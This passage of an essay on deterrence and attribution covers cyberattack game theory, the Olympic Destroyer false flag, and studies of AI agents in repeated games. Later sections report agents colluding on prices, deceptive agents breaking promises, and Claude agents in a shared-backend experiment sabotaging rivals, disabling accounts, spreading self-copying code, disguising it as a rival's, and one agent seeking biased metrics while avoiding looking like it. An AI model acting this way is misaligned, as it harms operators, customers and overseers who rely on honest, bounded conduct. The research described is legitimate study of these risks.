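Their example for identification has only one possible attacker, North Korea. At first, the United States can see only that an attack seems to come from North Korean servers, and this may be a false alarm. Then it discovers a piece of code that only North Korea uses, which it finds in a quarter of attacks.

| | Before the discovery | After the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that show only the server evidence | 75% | 50% |
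| Attacks in which the United States finds the code | 0% | 25% |
| Attacks that the United States misses | 25% | 25% |
| Chance of a false alarm when there is no attack | 25% | 25% |
| Chance of retaliation after server evidence alone | 67% | 33% |
| Chance of retaliation after finding the code | – | 100% |
| Share of opportunities at which North Korea attacks | 25% | 33% |

After the discovery, server evidence without the code is less convincing, because a real attack might well have revealed the code. If North Korea kept attacking at a quarter of its opportunities, only 40% of cases with server evidence alone would be real attacks, down from 50%, and the United States would not act on that evidence. North Korea therefore attacks more often, until real attacks again make up half of these cases.

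These examples show that better evidence can weaken deterrence, not that it usually does. The results also assume that attackers know how good the defender's evidence is. A secret improvement can only help the defender. In the model, reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence, as does detecting more attacks without getting worse at identifying the attacker. The defender also does better not to detect an attack that it can't attribute confidently enough to justify retaliation, because unsolved attacks cast doubt on the evidence against everyone else.

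### What changes when the defender commits itself in advance

In the model so far, the defender decides whether to retaliate after the attack, when the decision can no longer deter it. A government can instead commit itself beforehand, for example by issuing a military doctrine and penalising commanders who depart from it. Baliga and colleagues find that under the best such commitment, no attacker attacks more often than without it, and some may attack less. But the best commitment does not always involve retaliating more after every signal.

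In one of their examples, a clear signal appears after half of all attacks and a sixth of the time when there is no attack. An ambiguous signal appears a third of the time in both cases. Without a commitment, the defender retaliates half the time after either signal, and the attacker takes every opportunity to attack. With a commitment, the defender retaliates three quarters of the time after the clear signal and never after the ambiguous one. The amount by which attacking raises the attacker's risk of retaliation grows from

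(1/2 − 1/6) × 1/2 = 1/6 to (1/2 − 1/6) × 3/4 = 1/4.

This is enough to deter an attacker that would gain a quarter as much from attacking as it would lose from retaliation. Retaliating after the ambiguous signal deterred nobody, because that signal was equally likely whether or not the attacker attacked.

Richard Clarke, a former American security official, and Robert Knake have proposed holding governments responsible for every cyberattack launched from their territory. This rule might lead governments to punish hackers at home, but Baliga and colleagues object that a server's location is weak evidence of who is using it. As deterrence improves and real attacks become rarer, false alarms also make up a larger share of incidents.

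The model is less informative about how severe retaliation should be, because it ends once the defender has retaliated. Giving the defender a more destructive weapon always strengthens deterrence in the model, while giving it a milder one can weaken deterrence, because an unsure defender may use the milder weapon where it would otherwise have struck hard. But in practice an innocent target may strike back, as X did in the first example, so the loss from punishing the innocent, L, should include the harm from any feud that follows.

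### Olympic Destroyer

On 9 February 2018, a cyberattack disrupted the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. It shut down display monitors, according to Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* (2018). Reporters lost their wireless connection, and visitors could not print tickets because the Olympic website was down. The malicious program used in the attack became known as Olympic Destroyer.

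Olympic Destroyer resembled the work of several groups. Talos, Cisco's security research arm, found that it destroyed large files by wiping only their first 4,096 bytes, as a program from Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea, had done. Another company, Intezer Labs, found that it shared 18.5% of its code with a password-stealing tool used by a Chinese group, but both programs drew on code that anyone could download. It also spread through networks much as NotPetya, a program that damaged computers worldwide in 2017, had done. Talos concluded that the code alone could not identify the attacker and criticised the many people who had been quick to name one. Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) reached a similar conclusion five days after the attack and suggested that the mixture of clues might be a false flag.

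The strongest evidence against North Korea was a hidden record in the program. Microsoft's programming tools add this record, called a Rich header, to the programs they build, listing the tools used. SecurityWeek reported that the header in Olympic Destroyer was identical to one in a Lazarus program and matched nothing else in the database of the security company Kaspersky. Kaspersky's analysts noticed the match on 13 February but did not publicly blame anyone, because the match seemed too good to be true.

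The analysts explained why on their research site, Securelist. According to the header, the attackers had built the program with Visual Studio 6, an old Microsoft toolset. But its start-up code came from Visual Studio 2010, and it referred to a file that did not exist when Visual Studio 6 came out. The attackers had therefore copied the header from a Lazarus program. The analysts also found another version of the program, apparently built less than two hours after an attack on hotels in Pyeongchang. It had a genuine header, probably because the attackers were in a hurry and forgot to forge it. A simpler clue was the password, which was "123" in Olympic Destroyer, while Lazarus protected its programs with passwords of more than 30 characters, according to Axios' *Olympic Destroyer malware a false flag operation* (2018). The article also warned that wrongly blaming North Korea could have led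 to sanctions or even war.

On 24 February, about two weeks before Kaspersky published its analysis, the Washington Post reported that unnamed American officials believed Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, had carried out the attack and used North Korean internet addresses to hide its role. In October 2020, a grand jury in Pittsburgh indicted six GRU officers over this attack and others, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020). The indictment alleges that the hackers designed the code to look like the work of Lazarus, as Alston Privacy reports. It also accuses two of the officers of working on both NotPetya and Olympic Destroyer. An indictment is not a conviction, but if that accusation is correct, one of the early clues was genuine.

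The attackers may not have cared whether anyone retaliated against North Korea. An attacker trying to provoke retaliation would want the evidence to point consistently to one country, but Olympic Destroyer contained clues pointing to several groups. An attacker who only wants to avoid punishment can succeed by leaving the victim too unsure about every suspect, including the attacker, to retaliate. However, Kaspersky's analysts thought that blaming Lazarus was part of the plan, and the forged header supports this because copying it took unusual knowledge and effort.

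### Can patient investigation solve the problem?

Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, argue that people exaggerate how easily attackers can stay anonymous. Besides examining code, investigators consider who had a motive, who had the necessary skills and what intelligence agencies have learned from other sources. Russia, for example, had a motive to disrupt the Olympics because the organisers had banned its athletes from competing under their own flag after a doping scandal. Egloff, in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, agrees that attribution is slow but points out that investigators have identified those responsible for much of the significant activity.

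Attackers also make mistakes, and a single one may be enough to identify them. The founder of Silk Road, an online drug market, advertised it under a username that he had also used in a post containing his real email address. According to an American indictment, Chinese military hackers switched off parts of their system at lunchtime, at night and at weekends, matching office hours in Shanghai.

An attacker can quite easily fake its working hours, but not abilities it lacks. Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, required detailed knowledge of those machines and probably a set of them for testing, which few governments could have obtained. Evidence of ability can therefore rule out weak suspects, but a strong state can still pose as a weaker one.

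A source that the forger can't tamper with is especially valuable. Suppose V, whose evidence points to X with a confidence of only 0.55, also has an informant. The informant names the real attacker with probability 0.8 and each of the other two suspects with probability 0.1, and Z cannot influence what the informant reports. If the informant names Z, V's confidence that Z is guilty becomes

(0.55 × 0.8)/(0.55 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1) ≈ 0.83.

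If the informant names X, V's confidence in X's guilt rises to about 0.91. Both figures are well above the threshold of 2/3, so one independent source is enough to overcome the forgery. But V may be unable to reveal such a source without losing it, which makes the accused and everyone else harder to convince.

The record of solved cases may also overstate how often investigators identify the right attacker. Rid and Buchanan draw mostly on reports that security companies chose to publish, and they acknowledge that the most convincing evidence usually came from an attacker's mistake. If a false flag fooled everyone, we would count the case as solved even though we had blamed the wrong attacker.

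Political context can also mislead investigators, even when the attacker isn't trying to frame anyone. In 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible military action in Iraq, hackers working through Abu Dhabi broke into American military computers. Because of the timing, investigators at first blamed Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The hackers turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

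Rid and Buchanan also concede that a good investigation takes time and that political leaders may act before it is finished. If they do wait, retaliation comes later and deters less. With the payoffs used earlier, an offender gains 2 points from a single lapse and later loses 3. Punishment that comes k rounds after the offence deters only if 3δᵏ is at least 2. At a discount factor of 0.9, V can punish as late as the third round after the offence, but at 0.8 it must do so in the very next round.

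Even prompt and accurate blame may not deter an attacker. In the game by Edwards and colleagues, better attribution makes no difference when blame cannot hurt the attacker. For example, after North Korean hackers attacked Sony Pictures in 2014, the United States publicly blamed North Korea but had no comparable target to hit there, and the sanctions it imposed were largely symbolic.

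## Do AI agents answer restraint with restraint?

Researchers test whether AI agents reciprocate by observing how an agent treats a rival that has harmed it, as Godard did with her warblers. Most of these experiments use the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and most recent ones have large language models, the text-trained systems that run today's AI agents, as players. Many of these models answer harm with harm and restraint with restraint. But some retaliate more readily than they return to cooperation, and some behave quite differently when researchers change only the layout of their instructions.

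### Earlier findings

Early experiments used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries moves and learns to favour those that bring higher rewards. Two standard learners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma almost always ended up defecting for good. Each treated the other as a fixed part of its surroundings and ignored how its own defections led the other to defect. Defecting always brings a higher reward against a rival that never reacts, so both learned to defect.

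In 2018 Jakob Foerster and colleagues published a method that lets an agent estimate how its moves will change what the other agent learns next. Agents trained this way could learn to cooperate, but the method needed a lot of computation and each agent had to know the other's internal settings. In 2024 Duque and colleagues reduced the idea to a simpler rule, called Advantage Alignment. An agent learns to favour moves that also benefit the other agent if their shared history has gone well for it, and to avoid such moves if that history has gone badly. This builds reciprocity into learning, and pairs of such agents learned to play tit for tat.

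Standard learners sometimes do learn to cooperate, though. Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, had simple learning algorithms play each other under 36 combinations of reward, discount factor (the weight given to future rewards) and memory. The algorithms cooperated more when the reward for cooperation and the discount factor were high, and never when both were low. They hardly ever learned to punish a defection permanently. Some learned tit for tat or win-stay, lose-shift. Others learned a previously undocumented strategy, which cooperates only after both players have defected. Two players using it would alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

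Early language models were less sensitive to the incentives. When Kasberger and colleagues let ChatGPT play, it cooperated about as often as people do at middling values of the reward and the discount factor, but changing those values made little difference. According to *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), Akata and colleagues found in *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025) that GPT-4 tended not to forgive a single defection and did not respond to changes in the chance of another round. An agent that cooperates just as much when another round is unlikely can hardly be holding back for the sake of the future, and may just be following a pattern in its training text.

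### A game with accidents and messages

*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, November 2026) reports how language-model agents cope with execution errors. All the agents ran on Gemma-3-12B-it, an open model that is small by current standards, with 12 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). Two agents played the prisoner's dilemma for 30 rounds with the payoffs used here (5, 3, 1 and 0). After each agent had chosen, the software reversed its move with probability 0.1. The agents knew that unintended moves could happen, but not how often.

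The researchers gave each agent one of three roles. A neutral agent was to maximise its payoff, a benevolent one was not to deceive or exploit its opponent, and a deceptive one was to mislead its opponent for its own benefit. For each pairing, they ran 15 games in which the agents could send each other one sentence per round and 15 in which they could not.

The agents did not know that the game would last 30 rounds. They were told that the chance of another round was 70%. Without errors, this is just high enough for tit for tat to deter a single defection, which requires a chance of two thirds. With one move in ten reversed, the requirement rises to about 73%, because errors weaken the link between a defection and its punishment. A selfish player facing tit for tat therefore had slightly more reason to defect than to cooperate, and the agents' defections were not necessarily mistakes.

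In one game without messages, two neutral agents cooperated until round 6, when one defected to "probe the opponent's strategy", according to its private reasoning. After that, each retaliated just as the other returned to cooperation. By round 20 both had concluded that the other was unlikely to cooperate again, and they defected until the end. In a game with messages, two neutral agents both defected in rounds 16 and 17. One wrote that it was defecting this time but hoped both could cooperate from then on, and in round 18 both did.

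This difference held across the neutral agents' games. After mutual defection, a neutral agent returned to cooperation with probability 0.09 without messages and 0.22 with them. If two such agents choose independently, messages shorten the average wait until at least one tries cooperation from about six rounds to between two and three. The researchers also compared the agents' moves with a library of known strategies. Without messages, neutral agents most resembled harsh versions of tit for tat, such as one that retaliates twice for every defection, but with messages they resembled more forgiving versions.

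Even so, they were not very forgiving. In the payoff table that Tirapongprasert and colleagues use later in their analysis, two neutral agents average 2.33 points a round. Two tit-for-tat players making errors at this rate would average about 2.4 over 30 rounds, and two players who forgive a third of defections would average more than 2.7. The benevolent agents did even worse. Two of them averaged 1.90 points, and they intended to cooperate only 28% of the time without messages and 33% with messages. Being told not to exploit others evidently did not stop them from retaliating.

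The messages helped because the honest agents kept their word. Neutral agents broke 1.1% of their promises to cooperate and benevolent agents broke none, so a partner could treat an unexpected defection as an accident. Deceptive agents broke 84% of theirs, but they had been instructed to deceive, so this figure measures how well the model followed that instruction and is not evidence that it would deceive without one. Deception did not improve scores in this game either. A deceptive agent averaged 1.69 points a round against a neutral one, less than two neutral agents scored against each other, because its partner soon stopped cooperating.

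The researchers then looked for signs of intent inside the model. In rounds where a deceptive agent had promised to cooperate, they compared deliberate betrayals with accidents, in which the software had turned intended cooperation into defection. A classifier trained on the model's internal activity at the moment of decision distinguished the two perfectly, although the agents' written reasoning gave no indication of a planned betrayal. Such a classifier would solve the problem of misattributed intent if rivals could inspect each other's models, which competitors would rarely allow. The result also rests on only 25 accidents among the 1,261 rounds.

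Messages had the opposite effect in a four-player game. In each round, an agent either harvested apples for itself or cleaned up waste that would otherwise stop the apples from growing. Cleaning earned nothing, and waste built up unless at least two of the four agents cleaned. The table shows average points per round when one deceptive agent joined three others.

| Group | Deceptive agent, no messages | Deceptive agent, with messages | Each of the others, no messages | Each of the others, with messages |
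|---|---|---|---|---|
| With three benevolent agents | 3.76 | 7.13 | 2.14 | 1.38 |
| With three neutral agents | 3.92 | 7.87 | 2.03 | 1.21 |

The deceptive agent had said it would clean in 43% of the rounds in which it harvested. The others cleaned more often when they received such messages than when they received none. In the two-player game, a victim could reciprocate by defecting against the liar. Here, the only way to reciprocate was to stop cleaning, which would have hurt the honest agents as much as the liar.

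### How models respond to generous and exploitative partners

Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, tested the same Gemma model with a different method and found much less reciprocity. They had five small open models play 30-round games against computer opponents. Some opponents were generous and tended to sustain mutual cooperation, while others were extortionate, cooperating just often enough to profit from a partner who kept cooperating. In an earlier experiment, people cooperated less with extortionate opponents than with generous ones.

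Three of the five were reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. On average, their cooperation rate was 29 percentage points higher with generous opponents than with extortionate ones. The gap was 53 points for Qwen3-8B, 33 for a DeepSeek model and only 2 for Olmo-3-7B-Think. The other two, Gemma and Llama-3.1-8B, were instruction-tuned models, trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length first. They treated both kinds of opponent almost alike. Llama even cooperated more often after an opponent had exploited it than after mutual cooperation, which would make it easy to exploit.

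Gemma may have behaved differently in the two studies because its instructions differed. Tirapongprasert and colleagues asked it to think step by step about its long-run interest, while Jung and colleagues asked only for a move. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

But reasoning does not always lead to restraint. In some rounds, Qwen3-8B defected after calculating the payoffs for that round alone. If the opponent cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 3p on average, while defecting earns 5p + (1 − p), or 4p + 1, which is always larger. This reasoning is sound for a single round, but it leaves out how the opponent will respond in later ones. When Jung and colleagues added a sentence reminding the model that the best move in one round may not bring the highest total, the gap between its cooperation with generous and extortionate opponents grew from 53 to 80 points. The model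 could evidently reciprocate, but it did not always consider later rounds without a reminder. The same reminder did not help the instruction-tuned model that received it.

Larger models can reciprocate without a reminder. Anwar and Georgalos had 180 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money against OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. In each of the experiment's three versions, GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of at least 89% of games and rarely defected first. When people could not chat with it, cooperation broke down in 64% of games, and the person defected first in nearly all of those. Tit for tat best described the model's play in all three versions.

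Anwar and Georgalos also describe GPT-5.2 as unforgiving, as GPT-4 had been. Without chat, it punished a defection for 2.4 rounds on average, compared with 0.5 to 1.5 rounds for people. But they estimate that 40% of the people in these games always defected and another 40% never forgave a defection. Tit for tat keeps punishing such partners for as long as they defect, so the long punishments may reflect the people's behavior more than an unforgiving strategy by the model.

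One conversation before the game raised people's own cooperation from 49% to 84%, and letting them chat before every round added almost nothing. This is what we would expect if their partner starts by cooperating and seldom defects first, because cooperation then rarely needs repair. Conversation is needed more when moves can go wrong, as they did in the experiment with Gemma.

### Cooperation in the last round

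Some models cooperate even when they have nothing to gain from it later. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers. Each model played ten-round prisoner's dilemma games against other models and fixed strategies, knowing which round was the last. Overall cooperation ranged from 1.5% of moves for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

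These averages cannot show whether a model reciprocates, because a model that reciprocates looks the same as one that always cooperates when its partner is friendly. The last round is more informative.

| Model | Cooperation in earlier rounds | Cooperation in round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99–100% in round 1, then declining | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 87% in round 1, above 54% through round 9 | 0% |
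| GPT-5 Nano | under 3% in every round | under 3% |

Gemini 3 Pro behaved much as the theory of self-interested reciprocity would predict, cooperating when it expected further interactions and defecting when it did not. Affonso suggests that Claude Opus 4.6 may value cooperation for its own sake, but concedes that it may simply not have applied backward induction. Gemini is therefore dangerous to a rival near the end of a relationship, while Claude may keep cooperating with a partner it can no longer punish for betrayal.

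Operators also cannot assume that a new version of a model will behave like the old one. Cooperation fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano among OpenAI's smaller models, but rose from 8% to 57% among Google's Flash models. If two companies' agents have left each other alone for months, an update to either agent could end that restraint.

### A proof about reasoning agents

Experiments cover only the models and games that researchers choose. In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, Kang (2026) proved a general result about agents that learn from a rival's moves. The result concerns Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

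The agents in the proof assign probabilities to a set of hypotheses about the rival's strategy and update those probabilities by Bayes' rule after every round. They then draw one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and play the best reply to it, taking all future rounds into account. At first they may draw a wrong hypothesis and play badly. As evidence accumulates, they draw hypotheses that predict the rival's moves well, and their replies become nearly the best available. When all players reason like this, their play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game, without special training or a shared design.

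The proof assumes that each agent gives the rival's real strategy at least some probability from the start. It also assumes that every agent sees every move correctly, so it does not cover rivals who misread each other or blame the wrong party. The proof applies to the prisoner's dilemma but excludes some other games, such as rock-paper-scissors. Kang extends the result to agents that have to learn their payoffs from noisy experience. Whether real language models reason this way is an empirical question, and Kang cites earlier research in which they behaved roughly like Bayesian learners.

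Agents can reach equilibrium without restraint, since permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium. Kang also shows that agents that predict only the rival's next move and respond to it settle into an equilibrium of the single round. In the prisoner's dilemma, that equilibrium can only be mutual defection. Qwen3-8B reasoned this way when it calculated that 4p + 1 is larger than 3p.

Kang tested these predictions by having copies of another model, Qwen 3.5-27B, play each other in five repeated games. As predicted, agents that looked one step ahead could find an equilibrium of the single round, but agents had to plan for future rounds to sustain cooperation that depends on them.

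### Do pricing agents punish undercutting?

Companies that sell the same product face a similar choice. Each would gain customers by undercutting the others, but all earn more if none does. Companies that keep prices high are showing restraint towards their rivals, but their customers pay more as a result.

Economists study this with the Bertrand game, in which sellers set prices at the same time and customers buy from the cheapest. Suppose n sellers share a total profit of 1 per round at a high price. A seller that charges slightly less takes almost the whole profit once. If the others respond by selling at cost for ever, it earns nothing afterwards. Holding the price is worthwhile when

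(1/n)/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Restraint requires a discount factor of at least 1/2 with two sellers, 2/3 with three, and 7/8 with eight, so it should become harder to sustain as the number of sellers grows.

Simple algorithms can learn both to keep prices high and to punish undercutting. In simulations by Calvano and colleagues and by Klein, which Kasberger and colleagues summarise, after one algorithm undercut the high price, prices fell and then gradually rose again. This is good evidence of reciprocity, because the algorithms punished the undercutting and then stopped.

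Evidence from real markets is harder to interpret. Kang cites research by Assad and colleagues linking the adoption of pricing algorithms to higher profit margins in concentrated markets. But fast automatic pricing can also raise prices in ordinary competition, so higher margins alone do not prove that algorithms are rewarding each other's restraint.

Language models have raised prices too. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Bertrand games among three to eight AI agents with the same wholesale costs, each instructed to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by round 3. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". After Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents could still see each other's prices on a public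 listings board, and they matched them to the penny.

Such matching has at least two possible explanations. The agents may have kept prices up because each expected the others to respond to a price cut, or they may have chosen the same price because they were so alike. Anthropic presents the result as an example of the second, and its other experiments make that plausible. When 30 agents running on the same model started a programming project at the same moment, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with messages, its agents all defected at the same time.

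Matching a price cut would be a weak deterrent in any case. If one seller cuts its price by a penny and the others only match it in the next round, that seller takes the whole market for one round, then returns to an equal share at almost the same price. It could do this repeatedly. To deter a seller that reasons this through, the others would have to cut further than it did, and later raise their prices again to end the price war.

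The natural test for reciprocity would be to make one agent deliberately undercut the others, which Anthropic does not report doing. The others would be reciprocating if they cut their prices sharply and later raised them, as the learning algorithms did, but not if they ignored the cut or lowered their prices and kept them there. A second test would replace one agent with a model from another developer. Prices that depend on the agents sharing a model should become less stable, while prices that depend on the threat of retaliation could survive as long as the new agent understood the threat. The distinction makes no difference to customers, but it matters a great deal to a competition authority, because requiring sellers to use different models would address only the prices that depend on a shared model.

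### Would different instructions change the results?

Small changes to a model's prompt, the instructions it receives, can change its behaviour more than the rules of the game do. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas. Every agent received the same description of itself as a strategic player who tries to maximise its payoff. Two GPT-5.2 agents cooperated in 98.2% of moves when that description was written as a paragraph, but in only 23.0% when it was a bulleted list.

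The researchers also varied the wording of the game and how they presented its history. The table gives the largest difference in cooperation between any two versions, in percentage points.

| What the researchers changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout of the agent's description | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Wording of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
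| Presentation of past rounds | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

How past rounds were presented mattered least. Only GPT-5.2's change in that row was statistically significant, and it was small. This is mildly reassuring for research on reciprocity, because an agent has to read the history correctly to reciprocate. The effect of the layout is much more worrying, because it means that "GPT-5.2 plays tit for tat" describes the model's behavior under one particular set of instructions.

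These effects can be larger when agents interact with each other. Changing prose to a bulleted list shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against fixed computer opponents and by 75 points when two copies played each other. Reciprocity could explain the gap. If the list makes both agents slightly more likely to defect and each retaliates, a small initial difference becomes large by the end. But the effect on DeepSeek's model was smaller between two copies than against fixed opponents, so the pattern is not general.

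In an earlier paper, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) argued that conclusions should be no stronger than the checks behind them. By that standard, the overall cooperation rates of individual models are weak evidence about how those models behave elsewhere. Comparisons within a single experiment are more trustworthy because the researchers hold most of the prompt constant, but the remaining differences can still affect the results. In the experiment with Gemma, the agents without a message channel also read that they could not communicate with their opponent in any way. That sentence alone may have made them less cooperative.

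In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) had older models play games in English and Vietnamese, and found that the language sometimes affected behaviour as much as the choice of model did.

### Do toy games tell us anything about deployed agents?

The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation involving AI systems, doubts that more of these experiments would help. Its *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* gives several reasons. The games are far simpler than real situations, and they appear in training data, so a model may recognise the prisoner's dilemma and repeat a familiar answer. Models' behaviour depends heavily on details that should not matter, as the work on prompts confirms. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. An agent may cooperate only because it is bad at pursuing its own goals,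 in which case its restraint could disappear as it becomes more capable.

The argument about incompetence is somewhat weaker now. Gemini 3 Pro's defection in the last round and how quickly Anthropic's agents fixed prices suggest that recent models can pursue their own advantage quite well, but Llama's habit of rewarding exploitation is the kind of cooperation the foundation warns about. The concern about familiar games is harder to dismiss. A model trained on accounts of Axelrod's tournaments can play tit for tat in a game with two labelled options and still fail to recognize that deleting a competitor's files is a defection.

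The Cooperative AI Foundation proposes to study the properties that make an agent cooperative, one at a time and in many different settings. These include whether an agent keeps commitments that have become disadvantageous, how much it values future rewards, how well it judges whom to trust, and how easily others can exploit it. Researchers would also have to establish how each property affects interactions between agents. Games would still be useful for testing predictions about these effects.

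A test of reciprocity would measure separately whether an agent detects a harmful act, retaliates, and stops once the other side does. The experiments so far suggest that an agent can have some of these abilities without the others. Gemma's neutral agents retaliated readily but seldom made the first move towards peace, even though they could always identify their opponent and see every move it made.

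## What do AI agents do when they think a rival is working against them?

In the games described so far, each agent had a known opponent, and the rules labelled every harmful move as a defection. Agents working in real software don't get these labels, so an agent whose work has disappeared may have to guess whether somebody destroyed it on purpose.

### Three agents and one backend

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment on this problem, inspired by behaviour it had seen in real use. In each episode, three copies of the same Claude model ran on separate virtual machines (simulated computers). All three had to rewrite the same Python backend (the part of an online service that runs on a server), which was on a fourth machine. TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war* reports that one agent had to convert it to Go, another to Rust and the third to TypeScript.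 At the start, none of them knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model and watched each one for four hours.

The three tasks could not all succeed, because any agent that deployed its own version undid the other two agents' work. Agents on every model tested quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. The interference was real but unintended, since each agent was only following its own instructions.

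The agents then sabotaged each other with increasing aggression. They wrote programs that kept shutting down their rivals' programs, disabled their rivals' accounts and released malicious code that copied itself. The suspicion was now no longer mistaken because, as in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, an agent that answered an imagined attack with a real one gave its rivals good evidence that it was hostile.

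Some agents disguised their malicious code as another agent's, apparently to hide it. In reasoning that Anthropic quotes, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 planned to make its program look like a rival's so that the rival would leave it alone. Baliga and colleagues' model likewise predicts that attackers use false flags mainly to escape punishment. With three agents, such a disguise could also have led a victim to retaliate against the wrong rival, but Anthropic does not say whether this happened.

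Jeremiah Fowler, a security researcher, told TechRadar that two agents could cause a security incident simply because neither understands the other's intent or authority. That describes well how these conflicts began, but it explains less about the later stages, when some agents understood the situation and still considered using force.

### How the conflicts ended

Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four groups. A conflict ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to stop. The fourth group was conflicts that never settled.

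| Claude model | Outcome of the 120 episodes |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Most ended by force or never settled |
| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Most settled within two hours |
| Mythos 5 | 98% ended in a truce |

The figure for Mythos 5 overstates its agents' restraint. In some episodes with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, one agent won by locking the others out, then reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce. One Mythos Preview agent considered cutting off its two rivals' access and called this "very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues". It weighed that harm against an endless fight that would leave the service unusable. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating, and that they can take forceful action more quickly.

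The agents that made peace had usually worked out that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. They left each other messages in text files and the notes attached to code changes. They apologised, removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. An Opus 4.8 agent wrote that "my peers have behaved with integrity" and admitted that it had itself behaved badly by running a hidden program.

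This resembles contrite tit for tat, which depends on both sides agreeing about what happened. These agents all worked on the same machine and could see some of the same evidence, which may have made agreement easier.

In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to settle the dispute by comparing how well the backend ran in each language and letting the winner keep it. The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents lost and conceded gracefully, which meant abandoning their users' instructions. If the three agents had belonged to different companies, two of those companies would have lost the backend under an agreement they had never approved.

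### Did the agents expect restraint in return?

An agent that could lock out its rivals had a way to finish its task, so agreeing to a truce meant giving up an advantage. But we cannot tell from the experiment whether the agents gave it up because they expected their rivals to do the same. They may have concluded that sabotage was wrong, that only a human could decide which instruction should take priority, or that nobody could win the fight.

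The agents may not have needed a bargain. All three were copies of one model, and copies tend to reach the same conclusion in the same situation. If each decided separately to stop, the result would look much like an agreement. The same tendency may also explain the matching prices in Anthropic's pricing game.

A breach would help to separate these explanations, as with Godard's warblers. Researchers could replace one agent with a program that agrees to stop the sabotage but continues it, and see whether the others start fighting again. They could also tell the agents that the episode was about to end, as Affonso's models knew which round was the last. Anthropic does not report either test.

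### Do models excuse themselves and blame others?

The agents' readiness to assume hostility resembles a bias that psychologists call actor–observer asymmetry. People tend to blame their own failures on circumstances and other people's failures on character. For example, someone who arrives late blames the traffic, while the colleagues who were waiting suspect laziness.

*Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models share this bias. GPT-5.1 wrote 200 records of failed tasks for the study, leaving the cause of each failure open. In half of them, an agent was working for a human. In the other half, one agent planned the work and another carried it out. Each model tested judged every record twice, once as the agent that had failed and once as an outside auditor, choosing each time between a fault in the agent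 and an external cause.

The table shows the percentage of records on which a model's verdict depended on its role. "Typical" means the model excused the agent when speaking as that agent and blamed it when auditing. "Reverse" means the opposite.

| Model | Two agents: typical | Two agents: reverse | Human and agent: typical | Human and agent: reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 23 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
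| GPT-5 | 23 | 10 | 22 | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 23 | 5 | 17 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31 | 8 | 13 | 2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29 | 3 | 29 | 4 |
| QwQ-32B | 25 | 4 | 18 | 3 |

If the models were merely inconsistent, the two kinds of change would be about equally common. But when both parties were agents, the typical pattern was 13 to 26 percentage points more common than the other for every model.

GPT-5.1 seems almost free of the bias when the other party is human, but this is because it blamed the agent from both points of view in 94% of those cases. When the other party was an agent, it excused itself about as often as the other models did. So a model that readily accepts blame from its user may not accept it from a rival's agent.

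In roughly a quarter of these ambiguous failures, a model excused the agent when speaking as that agent and blamed it when judging from outside. Two rivals who disagreed in this way would each blame the other, which would be a problem for any truce that depends on contrition. But the failures were things like software bugs and misread requests, and nobody was accused of sabotage. The results show that a change of role shifts blame, but they don't show that it makes a model suspect a rival of sabotage.

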